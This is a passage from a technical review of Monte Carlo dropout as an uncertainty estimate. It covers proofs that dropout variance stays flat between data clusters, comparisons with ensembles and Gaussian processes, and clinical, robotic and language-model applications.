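Write $a_i(x)$ for the total input to hidden unit $i$, which is a linear function of $x$ plus an offset, and $m_i$ for the unit's learned outgoing weight. The unit contributes $m_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i(x))$ to the output if the mask keeps it and nothing otherwise. With keep probability $p$, the variance of this contribution is $p(1-p)$ times its square. The units drop out independently, so their variances add up:

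$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=p(1-p)\sum_i m_i^2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i(x))^2.$$

Each term is zero on one side of a boundary and rises like a parabola on the other. That makes it convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so the variance at any point between two inputs never exceeds the larger of the variances at those inputs. If the passes give the same output at both clusters, they also give the same output everywhere between them.

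Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) prove this result in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* and point out that a better optimiser, regulariser or prior can't change it, because the proof uses only the form of $q$. They also prove a weaker limit for independent normal distributions over the weights. On certain lines through the input space, the variance in the middle can't exceed the sum of the variances at the two ends.

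The convexity proof doesn't cover tanh units, whose squared output levels off, but a similar argument limits the variance in the gap. Between two inputs, $a_i(x)$ stays between its two end values, so the unit's squared output can't exceed the larger of its squared outputs at the ends. Summing over units shows that the variance in the gap is at most the sum of the variances at the two clusters. If these are equal, the standard deviation in the gap is at most 1.41 times that at the clusters.

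A convex predictive variance can be correct, as in the one-weight regression from the background section, where the exact variance is $1+x^2/6$. Foong and colleagues therefore checked what the exact posterior looks like for a network with 50 ReLU units, using two clusters of points in a two-dimensional input space. As references, they used a long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Gaussian process that the network converges to as its hidden layer becomes infinitely wide. The two were almost indistinguishable, and both were much more uncertain midway between the clusters than at them. MC dropout and independent normals were as confident in the middle as at the data. The model and its prior therefore imply more uncertainty in the gap than at the data, and both approximations miss this.

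Another experiment trained a 50-unit dropout network directly to reproduce a variance curve with a peak in the gap, instead of using the usual objective. The resulting variance was almost constant, too low in the gap and too high outside it.

*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) traces the problem to the independence of the outgoing weights. It compares independent normal distributions over these weights with a joint normal distribution that includes all their correlations. The correlated version was more uncertain in the gap, even though it treated the incoming weights as known.

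A network with three hidden units shows why correlations between weights matter. Let the units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, with outgoing weights $u$, $-2u$ and $u$. The output is a tent that has height $u$ at $x=0$, falls to zero at $x=\pm 1$ and stays zero beyond. If $u$ has a standard deviation of 0.5, the output has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the middle of the gap and zero at clusters located at $-1$ and $1$. If the three weights instead vary independently, each with the same standard deviation as before, the output's standard deviation is 0 at $-1$, 0.5 at $0$ and 1.41 at $1$, because the units' contributions no longer cancel at the right-hand cluster. Dropout has the same problem because it drops each unit independently.

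### Far from the data

The variance formula contains the input and the learned weights, but not the positions of the training inputs. Those positions can affect the spread only through their effect on the weights. Suppose that the training data again lie around $-1$ and $1$ and the dropout rate is 0.1. One network has learned a V shape, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and another has learned a hinge, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The standard deviations across passes are:

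| Learned function | $x=-10$ | $x=-1$ | $x=0$ | $x=1$ | $x=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V shape | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Hinge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 3 |

The hinge network has a spread of 3 at $10$ and zero at $-10$, although both inputs are equally far from the data. The spread grows on the right because a ReLU unit's output keeps rising there, so dropping the unit removes a larger amount. On the left the unit is off, so dropping it changes nothing. Splitting each unit into a hundred identical copies would make every number in the table ten times smaller.

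Deeper ReLU networks behave similarly. With any given mask, the network has finitely many linear pieces, so its output follows a straight line far enough out in any direction. The spread between masks then either grows in proportion to the distance or approaches a constant. This explains why the ReLU spread grew in Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide experiment, where the tanh spread stayed bounded.

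A growing spread can still warn that an input is unusual, but only if the network responds to whatever makes it unusual. If a sensor always read zero during training, its weights had no effect on the fit, and weight decay shrinks them to zero. When the sensor later reads 50, the output of each pass is unaffected, so the spread doesn't change. Under the exact posterior, those weights would keep their full prior variance because the data don't constrain them, and the predictions would become very uncertain.

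Dropping the inputs as well as the hidden units also limits how small the standard deviation can be. Foong and colleagues consider a network of any depth with a single input feature. With probability $1-p$ the mask removes that feature, and the network then gives the same output for every input. So if the standard deviation is below $\epsilon$ at two inputs, their mean predictions can differ by at most $2\epsilon\sqrt{2/(1-p)}$. At a dropout rate of 0.05, this is about $12.6\,\epsilon$. If the mean predictions at two training inputs are 2 apart, at least one of them must have a standard deviation of about 0.16 or more, however many observations there are.

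### What depth makes possible, and what training finds

The convexity result no longer holds with a second hidden layer. Foong and colleagues prove that a network with two hidden layers, enough units and no dropout on the inputs can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function on a bounded region. The proof holds for any dropout rate between 0 and 1.

The proof builds such a network. Two units in the second hidden layer have the same value $v(x)$ and outgoing weights of $+1$ and $-1$. If the mask keeps both or drops both, their contributions sum to zero. If it drops only one, the output moves up or down by $v(x)$. The pair adds nothing to the average prediction but adds a variance of $2p(1-p)\,v(x)^2$. The first layer can give $v(x)$ any shape, including a peak in the gap. With $p=0.9$ and $v(x)=1$ in the gap, the pair's standard deviation there is 0.42. Many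 other units each contribute a small share of the average prediction, so dropping a few of them barely changes the output.

The theorem covers only the mean and variance at single inputs, so it doesn't guarantee good joint predictions. It also doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network, and the dropout loss does little to favor one. At a fixed dropout rate, the loss consists of the expected error on the training data and the weight decay. A pair of cancelling units increases the weight decay, and neither term decreases when predictions vary more in regions without data.

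Experiments by Foong and colleagues support this explanation. They trained dropout networks with one to ten hidden layers of 50 units at a dropout rate of 0.05, and set the weight decay to match the prior of the reference Gaussian process. They then divided the Gaussian process's standard deviation by the network's at 300 points on the line through both clusters. The ratio, ideally 1, often reached about 10 between the clusters and fell somewhat below 1 at the clusters, and extra depth didn't help. With a narrower prior, the networks were less overconfident between the clusters but too uncertain at them. For one and two layers, Foong and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to confirm that the Gaussian process was a good reference. They didn't run it on deeper networks because it was hard to make sure it had converged.

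They also first fitted the mean and variance of a two-layer network directly to a reference posterior with high uncertainty in the gap, then switched gradually to the normal dropout objective. The uncertainty in the gap disappeared again, so the objective is at least partly responsible, and a failure to search widely enough can't fully explain the result.

A deep dropout network can still become less certain in a gap. Gal and Ghahramani's network did so in the gaps in the solar data, though not by enough.

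### Choosing labels by variance

Foong and colleagues tested whether this matters on real data by using the variance to choose training examples from the Naval dataset, which has 11,934 examples with 14 input features. Each method started with five randomly chosen labelled examples and then added 50 more, always picking the input with the highest predictive variance. The table shows the average root mean squared error over 20 repetitions. Always predicting the mean would give an error of about 1.

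| Model and selection | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, highest variance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| MC dropout, highest variance | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| MC dropout, random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The Gaussian processes are the infinitely wide versions of the same networks. Using their variance to choose which points to label reduced the error by about a factor of three compared with random selection. Using the variance from MC dropout made the error three times larger than random selection did in networks with one hidden layer. In deeper networks it made little difference, apart from an improvement of about 10% with three layers. Independent normals did even worse than MC dropout with one hidden layer, with an error of 0.94 compared with 0.15 for random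 selection.

Foong and colleagues found that the one-layer dropout network's uncertainty stayed high in clusters it had already sampled heavily, so it kept sampling them and missed others. This fits Osband's objection that dropout's spread need not shrink as data accumulate. Convexity probably isn't the main reason for the failure, because few inputs in 14 dimensions lie exactly between others, although Foong and colleagues chose this dataset partly because most of its variation lies along one direction. The result comes from only one dataset, and they already knew that approximate methods did badly on it.

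### A recent test with two yardsticks

Djupskås and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025. They generated data from a sine wave plus a random quadratic curve, using inputs between $-1.3$ and $1.3$ but none between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. The training sets had 15, 50 or 150 points. They compared MC dropout with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled using a self-tuning version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

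All three methods fitted the curve better with more data. The Gaussian process and the sampled network had narrow 95% intervals near the data and much wider ones in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. Dropout's intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. When Djupskås and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2, dropout's intervals became wider near the data, but they were still no wider in the gap.

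The same pattern appeared with two input features and a circular hole in the training data. The Gaussian process was more uncertain inside the hole. The dropout network made large errors there but estimated the same variance as everywhere else, even though it had 10,000 training points and the Gaussian process had only 500.

Pooling networks trained from different random seeds improved the results. The networks disagreed most where there was little data, so their combined predictions had wider intervals in the gap and at the edges. When Djupskås and colleagues left out dropout, the combined intervals looked even more like those of the Bayesian methods, so the useful variation came from the random seeds rather than the dropout masks.

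The comparison has several limits. The one-dimensional tests used only one small network design, with two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate fixed at 0.15. The dropout network used ReLU units and the sampled network used tanh units, so they differed in their prior assumptions as well as in the approximation. The weight decay was the same for every training set size, but under Gal and Ghahramani's formula it should fall to a tenth when the data grow from 15 to 150 points. The networks may also have fitted the curve poorly. Their mean squared error averaged 0.384 over 100 seeds, compared with about 1 for always predicting the mean, if that figure refers to the standardised data. Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting the method would require further experiments.

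The earlier experiments by Foong and colleagues avoid two of these problems, because their Gaussian process corresponds to the same ReLU network and they matched the weight decay to its prior. They also found that dropout networks with two hidden layers had too little uncertainty in a gap. Given both studies, the mismatch in nonlinearity is unlikely to explain the result. But both used small networks and low-dimensional inputs, so they don't show how large the problem is for an image classifier.

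### Deep ensembles and shifted data

Larger networks usually have no reference posterior, so researchers mostly compare methods by how well they predict and by their calibration, or how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Deep ensembles have been the main competitor to Monte Carlo dropout since Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed them in 2017.

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested ensembles, MC dropout and other methods on shifted data. In such tests, researchers corrupt the inputs more and more severely, for example by adding noise or blur to photographs, and track how accuracy and calibration change. According to Gillis and Trappenberg's summary, ensembles deteriorated most gradually. MC dropout generally did worse, especially at detecting inputs from outside the training distribution. Good calibration on ordinary test data only weakly predicted good calibration on shifted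 data.

The usual explanation, from Fort and colleagues (2020), resembles the mode collapse that Pop and Fulop suspected. Separately trained networks end up in different low-error regions of weight space, with high-error barriers between them, and make noticeably different predictions. The thinned versions of one dropout network stay close to a single solution, so their predictions are much more alike. The improvement that Djupskås and colleagues got from pooling seeds fits this explanation.

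In a July 2026 review, Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the gold standard. They rate MC dropout as medium for both calibration and detecting unfamiliar inputs, meaning clearly better than using the highest softmax probability but worse than an ensemble. Ensembles get the highest rating for both. The ratings are rough because they combine studies with different networks, datasets and kinds of shift. The scale also uses deep ensembles as the reference point for its top rating, so it can't provide independent evidence that ensembles are best.

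Gillis and Trappenberg also report reasons to discount part of the ensembles' lead:

- It narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated.
- On ordinary test data, common measures overstate the gains unless the researcher calibrates all the methods first.
- Much of the benefit may be available at a lower cost than that of a full ensemble.
- Five networks take five times as much training as one, and many comparisons don't correct for this.

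MC dropout needs only one trained network, so a fair comparison might give it a larger network or a longer search for good settings. It does better in some tests than the general ranking suggests. On single inputs in the Neural Testbed, its error equalled a deep ensemble's. In Pop and Fulop's image experiments, ensembles were more accurate with dropout left on at prediction time, so dropout and ensembling can complement each other.

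Some newer methods use a single pass through one network, without masks, to measure how far an input's internal representation is from those of the training examples. They need a network whose representation preserves distances. In the review, this group has the highest rating for detecting unfamiliar inputs, with the caveat that the results depend on the architecture and the training. These methods suggest that a direct measure of distance can replace an approximate posterior for this task.

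### How close are the better methods to the posterior?

A method can do better under shift without being closer to the exact posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg cite the long Hamiltonian runs by Izmailov and colleagues (2021) as the gold standard for reference posteriors, and say these runs confirm that approximations that need little compute often differ substantially from the posterior. Yet they give sampled Bayesian networks the same medium rating as MC dropout for detecting unfamiliar inputs and for calibration. If that rating is right, even a near-exact posterior would not match an ensemble at these tasks, at least with the priors people commonly use. A low score under shift is therefore weak evidence that dropout approximates the posterior badly. The comparisons in gaps are better evidence of this because they hold the model fixed and compare the approximation with a reference.

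The choice of method depends on what the estimates are for. Working out what a particular prior and dataset imply requires an accurate posterior. But a method with no Bayesian justification may be better for warning that a camera lens is dirty, as long as tests show that it gives the warning.

### Extrapolating in a turbulence model

In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on a problem where they could compute the correct answer for every input. Simulations of turbulent flow use formulas called closures to represent motions too small to simulate directly. Grogan and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce one such formula, with two inputs, three outputs and no noise. In two experiments, they trained on only part of the input space and tested on all of it.

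They used an ensemble of 40 networks, MC dropout, a variational normal distribution with correlations between all the weights, and an exact Gaussian process. Miscalibration in the table is the area between the intended and actual coverage of the prediction intervals. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is the worst possible.

| Method | Error, first region | Miscalibration, first region | Error, second region | Miscalibration, second region |
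|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.038 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.116 |
| MC dropout | 0.043 | 0.485 | 0.059 | 0.439 |
| Correlated normal | 0.028 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.127 |
| Gaussian process | 0.018 | 0.363 | 0.028 | 0.289 |

Dropout's errors were close to the ensemble's in the first experiment and smaller than the correlated normal's in the second, but its intervals were almost as badly calibrated as possible. Its negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was about $1.2\times10^9$ in the first experiment and $2.3\times10^{10}$ in the second, compared with about $-6\times10^6$ for the ensemble in both. If these totals cover all three outputs at the 490,000 test points, a typical dropout error was about 40 predicted standard deviations in the first experiment and 175 in the second.

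The dropout rate largely explains this. Grogan and colleagues used a rate of 0.1%, and the stated 963 parameters imply 60 hidden units. About 94% of the masks then drop no hidden unit and give identical predictions, so the experiment is weak evidence about MC dropout at ordinary rates. It does show how the method can fail for someone who mainly wants accuracy. In a small network with little redundancy and noise-free data, dropping any unit reduces accuracy, so the most accurate rate is close to zero, and at that rate the estimated uncertainty nearly disappears.

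The methods also differed in where their uncertainty was high. In the second experiment, the largest errors were not at the inputs furthest from the training data. The ensemble's uncertainty followed the errors better than that of the other methods, whose uncertainty mostly increased with distance from the training data. The ensemble was still overconfident along the border of the training region, and it used 40 networks, many more than most users would train. The Gaussian process predicted best, but its intervals were poorly calibrated, partly because they were too wide where its errors were small.

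### Why the missing density is not the cause

Like Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble consists of point masses, so it has no density over the weights. It also has far fewer points. If the lack of a density made uncertainty estimates poor, an ensemble's estimates should be poor too.

The tent from the gap example separates the two properties. Take an ensemble of just two networks, one with $u=0.5$ and the other with $u=-0.5$. They agree at both clusters and differ in between, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the middle of the gap. So two point masses can do what no dropout distribution can do with one hidden ReLU layer, even with millions of masks. Independent normals have a density and still can't do it on the lines that the theorem covers. For networks with one hidden ReLU layer, the four cases are:

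| Approximate posterior | Density over the weights | Can be sure at both clusters and unsure between them |
|---|---|---|
| Independent normals | yes | no, on the lines covered by the theorem |
| Normal with correlations | yes | yes |
| MC dropout on hidden units | no | no |
| Ensemble of two networks | no | yes |

In this example, it matters whether the weights can vary together. Each ensemble member has its own full set of weights, so training can coordinate them within each network. Dropout removes units independently, and all its points depend on a single set of learned weights. Adding the tiny normal noise that Gal and Ghahramani suggested would give dropout a density but would not change its overconfident predictions.

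The approximate posterior's lack of a density causes the earlier problems with the KL divergence, but ensembles have those problems too. The errors in the gap between training data come from where the posterior's point masses lie in weight space.

Random starts don't guarantee well-placed points, though. Grogan and colleagues cite an example by Gal in which the members of an ensemble collapse onto the same function. The same happens in the one-weight regression, whose loss has a single minimum at $w=1$. Every member ends up there, so the ensemble's spread is zero, although the exact posterior standard deviation is 0.41. Pearce and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2020, the anchored ensemble, which pulls each network towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero. The members then stay different where the data don't determine the weights.

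## Decisions that rely on the estimates

The harm from overconfidence on inputs unlike the training data depends on how the estimates are used. A hospital that sends its most uncertain cases to a doctor needs estimates that rank the cases correctly. If it instead weighs the harm of a mistake against the effort of a review, it needs correct probabilities. MC dropout can rank cases well enough for the first use even when its probabilities are too inaccurate for the second.

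### Ranking cases and weighing costs

Suppose a network misdiagnoses case A with probability 12% and case B with probability 3%, but Monte Carlo dropout estimates these probabilities as 4% and 1%. A doctor who has time to review only one case would pick A with either set of numbers, so the arbitrary scale of the spread in dropout's predictions doesn't affect her decision.

Suppose an error carries a loss of 100, a review carries a loss of 5, and a review always catches the error. Accepting a case has an expected loss of 100 times its error probability, so review is better when that probability is above 5%. With correct estimates, the hospital reviews A and loses 5, but if it estimates A's error probability at 4%, it accepts A and has an expected loss of 12. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (Maganti and Gowda, 2026) starts from this threshold,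 known as Chow's reject rule, and also examines the effect of reviewer mistakes. If a review catches only 80% of errors, the threshold rises to 6.25%.

*Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician who prescribes a drug if a measured quantity is above a limit. Suppose the estimate has a symmetric 95% interval whose lower end is at the limit. The true value then has a 2.5% chance of being below the limit. If the interval really covers only 80%, that chance is 10%, and four times as many patients in this position get a drug they don't need.

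Well-calibrated confidence doesn't necessarily rank correct predictions above wrong ones. The usual measure of calibration, the expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. A classifier that is right about 90% of images and 90% confident about every one has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence can't help anyone choose which images to check. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the averaging can hide wrong predictions made with as much confidence as the right ones.

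The number of passes matters more when a decision weighs the harm of possible outcomes than when it only ranks cases. If one mask in a thousand predicts a dangerous outcome, fifty passes have about a 5% chance of showing it at least once, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000 passes. *TrustNet*, a system for detecting strokes in CT scans, uses 20 passes because accuracy levelled off at around ten. That is sensible for accuracy, which depends on the average prediction, but it doesn't show that 20 passes are enough to find rare predictions. Even with thousands of passes, the share of masks that predict an outcome may not match how often the outcome occurs.

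### Referral in eye screening

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) ran an early large test of MC dropout for referral in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*. They trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, on retinal photographs from a Kaggle competition, with dropout at a rate of 0.2 after every convolutional layer. The test set had 53,576 images from the competition and 1,200 from Messidor, a separate dataset not used for training. They ranked the test images by the standard deviation across passes, removed the most uncertain ones as if referring them to a doctor, and measured the AUC on the rest. The AUC is the chance that a random diseased image gets a higher score than a random healthy one.

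| Test images | Disease to detect | No referral | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | mild or worse | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Kaggle | moderate or worse | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor | mild or worse | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor | moderate or worse | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

Referral helped in every row. Leibig and colleagues also tested referral by the softmax output of a single pass without dropout and by a Gaussian process fitted to the network's last hidden layer, and both did worse than dropout uncertainty. For mild disease on the Kaggle images, referring up to about 30% of cases by the single-pass softmax was worse than referring cases at random. When the threshold on the dropout standard deviation was 0.2, nearly 20% of the referred images came from ambiguous patients, who had one healthy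 and one diseased eye, compared with about 8% of the rest.

Leibig and colleagues conclude that these improvements require a Bayesian method. But they found that the entropy of the averaged prediction ranked images about as well as the standard deviation did. The gain may therefore come from averaging over dropout masks, which gives better probabilities, rather than from separating ignorance from noise.

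The method was less reliable on images unrelated to the task. Leibig and colleagues gave the networks 49,101 everyday photographs from ImageNet. The spread of the predictions was higher on average than for retinal images, but the distributions overlapped, particularly when the task was to detect mild disease. A threshold on the spread would therefore not have caught the photographs reliably. The spread was already high for many retinal images, and it depended on uncertainty about where the boundary between healthy and diseased lies, which has little to do with whether an image shows an eye.

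Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, extended the referral test to a dozen methods and a change of country. They trained on photographs from the United States and tested on further photographs from the same source and on 2,929 from India, taken with different equipment. Each dropout network made five passes, and the entropy of the averaged prediction decided which images to refer. The table shows the AUC in percent on the images that remained:

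| Method | US, no referral | US, 50% referred | US, 70% referred | India, no referral | India, 50% referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 87.4 | 91.1 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 |
| MC dropout | 91.4 | 95.3 | 97.4 | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| Deep ensemble, 3 networks | 90.3 | 91.7 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 |
| Independent normals | 83.3 | 85.5 | 88.2 | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 |
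| 3 dropout networks pooled | 92.5 | 95.8 | 97.7 | 94.1 | 86.8 | 62.3 |

On the US images, a single dropout network did better than an ensemble of three ordinary networks at every referral rate. On the Indian images, the dropout network's AUC fell from 94.0 to 65.3 after it referred its least certain 70% of cases to a doctor. Random referral would have left the AUC at about 94. Some of the drop could reflect a change in the mix of remaining patients, but accuracy on those patients also rose only from 86.8% to 88.2%.

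A developer could easily miss this problem, because before any referral the AUC was higher on the Indian images than on the US ones. The ranking of methods on familiar data also did not predict which ones would work after the change of country. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019), a forerunner of the benchmark, had found dropout and ensembles consistently better than independent normals, but independent normals were among the few methods that still worked on the Indian images.

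A shift in disease severity did not have this effect. Band and colleagues also trained networks on eyes with at most moderate disease and tested them on severe cases. MC dropout reached 100% accuracy after referring about half of the images, and an ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to match it. Severe disease shows many of the same signs as moderate disease, only stronger, whereas a new camera can change every image.

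### Clinical studies from 2025 and 2026

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, got a much worse result for dropout on a similar task. They trained networks to detect glaucoma in 101,442 retinal photographs, about 3% of which showed the disease. As a network defers more of the uncertain cases, its balanced accuracy on the rest should rise. It rose with the plain softmax, a Bayesian neural network and SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to the weights visited during training, but fell steadily with MC dropout. MC dropout also gave the worst results of the uncertainty methods on images with added noise or blur.

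The single-pass softmax failed and dropout succeeded in 2017, but the reverse happened in 2025. The placement of dropout might explain the difference. Leibig and colleagues applied it after every convolutional layer, while Wundram and Baumgartner applied it once, after the final pooling layer, and made only ten passes. They didn't test other placements, so this remains a guess. However, Maganti and Gowda varied the placement and found that dropout only in the last part of the network gives considerably worse estimates.

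Maganti and Gowda studied segmentation, where a network classifies each pixel of an image, for example as polyp or background. A reviewer can then correct the least certain pixels or regions. They compared dropout with test-time augmentation, which runs flipped and rotated copies of an image through a network without dropout and measures how much the outputs differ. The scores below give the chance that a wrongly classified pixel has a higher variance than a correctly classified one:

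| Images | Dropout, 6 passes | Dropout, 50 passes | 6 transformed copies | Ensemble of 5 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal vessels (DRIVE) | 0.839 | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.806 |
| Retinal vessels (FIVES) | 0.852 | 0.878 | 0.858 | 0.881 |
| Skin lesions | 0.803 | 0.840 | 0.867 | 0.896 |
| Polyps | 0.832 | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.908 |

Six passes were too few for dropout, and using fifty improved every score. But six transformed copies did at least as well as fifty dropout passes on three of the four datasets. A simpler method, which needs no extra passes, is to rank pixels by how far the predicted probability is from 0.5. With two classes, this gives the same ranking as the entropy or the margin. Across nine combinations of dataset and network, the transformed copies beat this ranking in seven, by a small amount on average, and lost in two. The error-detection score was also a poor guide to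 what a reviewer would gain. In four of the nine combinations, the method with the best score was not the one that caught the largest share of errors when 20% of the pixels were reviewed.

MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, tested dropout on models that predict side effects and survival after radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. For trouble swallowing, accuracy rose from 0.8 to over 0.9 when they set aside the half of patients whose predictions were less certain, whether they measured certainty with 50 dropout passes or an ensemble of ten networks. Across all the outcomes, the ensembles' certainty matched their accuracy best. Adding dropout did not clearly reduce predictive performance compared with the original models.

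Two of the problems from earlier sections recurred in this study. Mutual information was the least stable measure. MacRae and colleagues attribute this to subtracting one small entropy from another, which amplifies the sampling noise, and they advise against using mutual information for such models. The dropout estimates also didn't shrink when the models were trained on more patients, although their predictions improved. Ensembles did little better, since their variance and mutual information fell for only one of the four outcomes. The cohorts had only 1,205 and 340 patients, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. MacRae and colleagues chose dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.2 based on predictive performance. *Leveraging deep learning to infer continuous predictions from ordinal labels* uses the same two values for three imaging tasks and describes the choice as empirical, but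 neither procedure checks whether the spread of the dropout predictions is the right size.

In a larger study, the spread, measured as the standard deviation, did fall with more training data, but it rose when longer training led to overfitting. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise eight findings in chest X-rays, using between about 138 and 137,593 images. They kept the dropout rate at 0.1 and made 30 passes. Part of the fall may come from the scale of the raw scores. If the scores from different passes range from 0 to 2, the probabilities range from 0.50 to 0.88, but if the scores range from 4 to 6, the probabilities range only from 0.982 to 0.998. A network that has become more confident therefore shows less spread even if its raw scores vary as much as before.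 The scale of the scores can't explain the rise during overfitting, when the predictions stayed close to 0 or 1.

In the same study, ranking predictions by confidence alone detected the classifier's errors with an AUC of 0.74. Adding the dropout spread raised this to 0.77, a small but statistically clear improvement. Hauke and colleagues then gave the classifier's results for 500 cases to an AI agent that had to either commit to a diagnosis or ask for further checks. The agent caught 63% of the errors when given the raw probabilities and standard deviations, and 79% when given a simple flag computed from the same numbers. On the less reliable findings, the rate at which the agent committed to a wrong diagnosis fell from 8.5% to 2.7%.

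Both figures in that last drop come from an agent that had the dropout estimates, so the comparison shows the effect of the flag rather than of dropout itself. The flag also helped when Hauke and colleagues computed it from the predictions alone. With the flag, the agent also became more cautious, escalating 84% of the unreliable findings instead of 66%. If these percentages all refer to the same set of findings, the agent committed to 34% of them without the flag and 16% with it, and about 25% and 17% of those commitments were wrong. More escalation alone would have reduced the wrong commitments from 8.5% to about 4% of the findings. No clinicians took part, so the study doesn't show how doctors would respond to the flags.

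*Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* shows that uncertainty estimates can rank cases usefully while being poorly calibrated. The high-uncertainty group contained 60% of the errors, and deferring the most uncertain 30% of cases raised accuracy on the rest above 95%. But the expected calibration error was 0.076, worse than that of all four classical methods in the comparison. Two of those methods, a random forest and a support vector machine, were also more accurate. A clinic could use these estimates to decide which patients to review first, but should not put them directly into a cost calculation.

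### Robots and language models

A moving robot has to make decisions many times a second, usually without a human to consult, but it can slow down when it is uncertain. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017), Kahn and colleagues built a controller that does this for a quadrotor and a small car. They trained several networks on different resamples of the data and ran them with dropout to predict the probability of a collision. The controller moved more cautiously where the predictions varied, and it had fewer dangerous collisions during training than the methods they compared it with. Because the networks differed in their training data as well as their dropout masks, this result doesn't show how much dropout contributed.

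Such a controller fails most seriously when the spread does not grow on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the robot slows down when the average collision probability plus twice the standard deviation exceeds 5%. On a familiar course, with an average of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.5%, the total is 2% and the robot goes at full speed. In an unfamiliar corridor with the same average, a standard deviation of 3% would bring the total to 7% and slow the robot down. If the standard deviation does not grow, as in the gap experiments of the previous section, the total stays at 2% and the robot enters the corridor at full speed.

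Systems under time pressure are also likely to run too few passes. At 20 decisions a second, 50 passes per decision requires 1,000 passes a second. Five passes per decision is much easier to achieve, but if the outputs are roughly normal, a standard deviation estimated from five values has a typical error of about 35%.

A common way to estimate a language model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary. This captures uncertainty about the weights only if the weights differ between samples. With fixed weights, it measures the spread of a single predictive distribution, and the mutual information between answer and weights is zero. For example, a model asked to predict a fair coin flip will give varied answers however much it has learned, and a model that gives a wrong answer nearly all the probability will keep repeating it.

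*CLIN-LLM*, a system for diagnosis and treatment suggestions, varies the weights only in a small part of its network. It runs several dropout passes through the classification head, the final part that turns the language model's internal representation of the input into a diagnosis, and flags cases with high variance for human review. This takes little compute because only the head has to run repeatedly. But the variance leaves out any uncertainty about the weights before the head. If the language model represents an unusual description incorrectly, every pass starts from the same error, and the passes may well agree. The variance also covers only the diagnosis, so errors in the treatment text need a separate check.

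Turning on dropout at inference also doesn't give an approximate posterior for a language model that was trained without it. The variational argument relies on training with random masks. Without that training, the spread of the predictions only shows how sensitive the network is to losing units it was trained to use.

### Remedies and what they guarantee

Recalibration corrects wrong probabilities by grouping held-out cases by their estimated error probability and replacing each estimate with the error rate observed in its group. If 60 of 500 cases with an estimate of 4% turn out to be wrong, the new estimate is 12%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Isotonic regression maps old estimates to new ones with a step function that never reverses the order of two cases. Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw scores by one number chosen on held-out data. With two classes,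 both methods leave the cases in essentially the same order, so they can correct an expected-loss calculation but can't improve a poor ranking. The corrected probabilities hold only for cases like the held-out ones.

A user who needs a better ranking can train a small model to predict the network's errors from the spread, the confidence and other features. In one of Maganti and Gowda's tests on polyps, this raised the share of errors caught in a 20% review from 58% to 87%. The model needs enough labelled cases, though, and one of their datasets had only four images for this. Hauke and colleagues used a similar error detector for their flags, and set its threshold to maximise sensitivity plus specificity. That threshold ignores costs and flags any case whose error probability is above the average error rate. For a network that is wrong 20% of the time, it would accept many cases that should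 be reviewed under the earlier costs of 100 and 5.

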